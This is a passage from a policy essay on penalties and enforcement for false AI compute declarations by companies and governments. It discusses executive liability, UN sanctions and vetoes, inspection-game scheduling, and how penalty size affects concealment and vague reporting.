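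Fines and bans fall on the company, but an individual decides what to declare. U.S. law requires chief executives of listed companies to certify their companies' financial reports, and one who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million. Dean and Larsen's proposal to move compute disclosures into financial reports would use this kind of liability. A similar rule for compute could require a named executive to sign the figures and record who supplied them.

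Holding individuals liable can discourage companies from correcting their own declarations. Angelucci and Han, who studied corporate crime, observe that schemes for companies to report their own violations often also protect the employees involved from individual sanctions. If a compute regulator removed that protection, an executive who had signed a false figure would have a strong reason to stop the company from correcting it. The regulator could instead protect those who reported the falsehood promptly and prosecute those who tried to suppress it.

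### When the declarant is a government

A regulator can take a company to court over a false declaration, but no court can simply fine a government and collect the money. If the IAEA's board finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, the agency's statute lets it cut off technical assistance, ask for the return of materials it supplied and suspend the state's membership rights. The board also reports the case to the UN Security Council, which can order all UN members to impose sanctions. The Chemical Weapons Convention has similar penalties, which range from the loss of voting rights, as happened to Syria, to a referral to the Council.

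The process formally ends at the UN Security Council, but any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a resolution. In February 2017, Russia and China vetoed sanctions over the use of chemical weapons in Syria. The problem would be worse for an AI treaty led by the United States and China, since each could veto any sanctions against itself.

Suppose a government values a secret training run at $10 billion, would keep the results even if it were caught, and would lose $40 billion if other governments imposed sanctions. If the chance that they impose sanctions after detecting the run is one in four, the expected penalty is $10 billion, so even certain detection would leave the government no worse off than if it had complied. Governments may also value a military advantage so highly that no plausible economic sanction would outweigh it.

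One way around the veto is to make sanctions automatic. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, earlier UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not block their return. France, Germany and the United Kingdom used this procedure in 2025, although Russia and China disputed that it was valid.

Parties to an AI treaty could also respond on their own by cutting off chip exports or resuming the training they had given up. The violator would then lose much of its lead. But the response would also end the restraint the treaty was meant to secure, so the other parties might prefer to overlook a small violation. To make their threat more credible, they could agree in advance on smaller responses to smaller violations.

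### Whether heavy penalties backfire

Harsher penalties do not always improve compliance. In an inspection game about doping in sport, Kirstein found that increasing the punishment did not make athletes more likely to comply. In simple games of this type, a larger fine lets inspectors check less often while keeping the other side just as uncertain about whether to cheat, so violations may stay at the same level.

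Inspectors can avoid this by committing in advance to a level of checking, which *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) calls leadership. The inspectorate publishes how often it will check but keeps secret which records it will check. *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) found that when an inspector commits to a random schedule, the inspected party acts legally as long as some inspections remain. If a regulator had four site visits a year and used the last one in September, a developer would have three months to train in secret. The regulator would avoid this gap if there were a small chance of a visit every week, with no annual quota.

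Heavy penalties can also lead a developer to spend more on hiding its lie. Suppose a developer could pay for better concealment that cuts its chance of detection from 40 to 10 percent. The table shows its average gain or loss from a lie worth $100 million, before subtracting the cost of concealment.

| Penalty | Without concealment | With concealment | Most the concealment is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
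| $100 million | +$20 million | +$80 million | $60 million |
| $400 million | −$100 million | +$50 million | $150 million |
| $900 million | −$300 million | $0 | $300 million |

The last column shows the difference between the two results, which is the most that a developer already set on lying would pay for the better concealment. It grows with the penalty, so the objection holds for such developers. But at $900 million, lying no longer pays even with the better concealment, so a developer that has not already decided to lie should be honest. At $400 million, lying pays if the concealment costs less than $50 million. A moderate penalty can therefore encourage concealment without preventing the lie. If concealment could reduce the detection probability to well below 10 percent, even the largest penalty in the table would have this effect, and the regulator would need better detection.

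Developers might also respond with vague declarations. A statement such as "most of our compute supported existing products" is hard to prove false, and a good-faith exception like California's makes it harder. Dean and Larsen, who worry about companies drifting into favourable classifications, recommend that each disclosure state that the company has not classified capabilities research as something else or left out compute it uses elsewhere.

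A compute regulator could go further and require each declaration to state the number of chips at each site, the dates each run started and ended, and the FLOP total with a margin of error. An honest developer could state its uncertainty without risking a penalty, as long as the true figure fell within a reasonable margin. A blank or evasive answer would count as a failure to declare.

The penalty for refusing to answer has to be at least as high as the penalty for lying, or a developer with something to hide will refuse. For developers of general-purpose models, the AI Act sets the same maximum fine for both. Its rules for other AI systems are less consistent. According to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XII*, a company that gives false information to a national authority risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1 percent of its turnover, while many of the violations it might be hiding carry up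 to 3 percent. The company could be better off risking the smaller fine for a false answer than admitting the violation.
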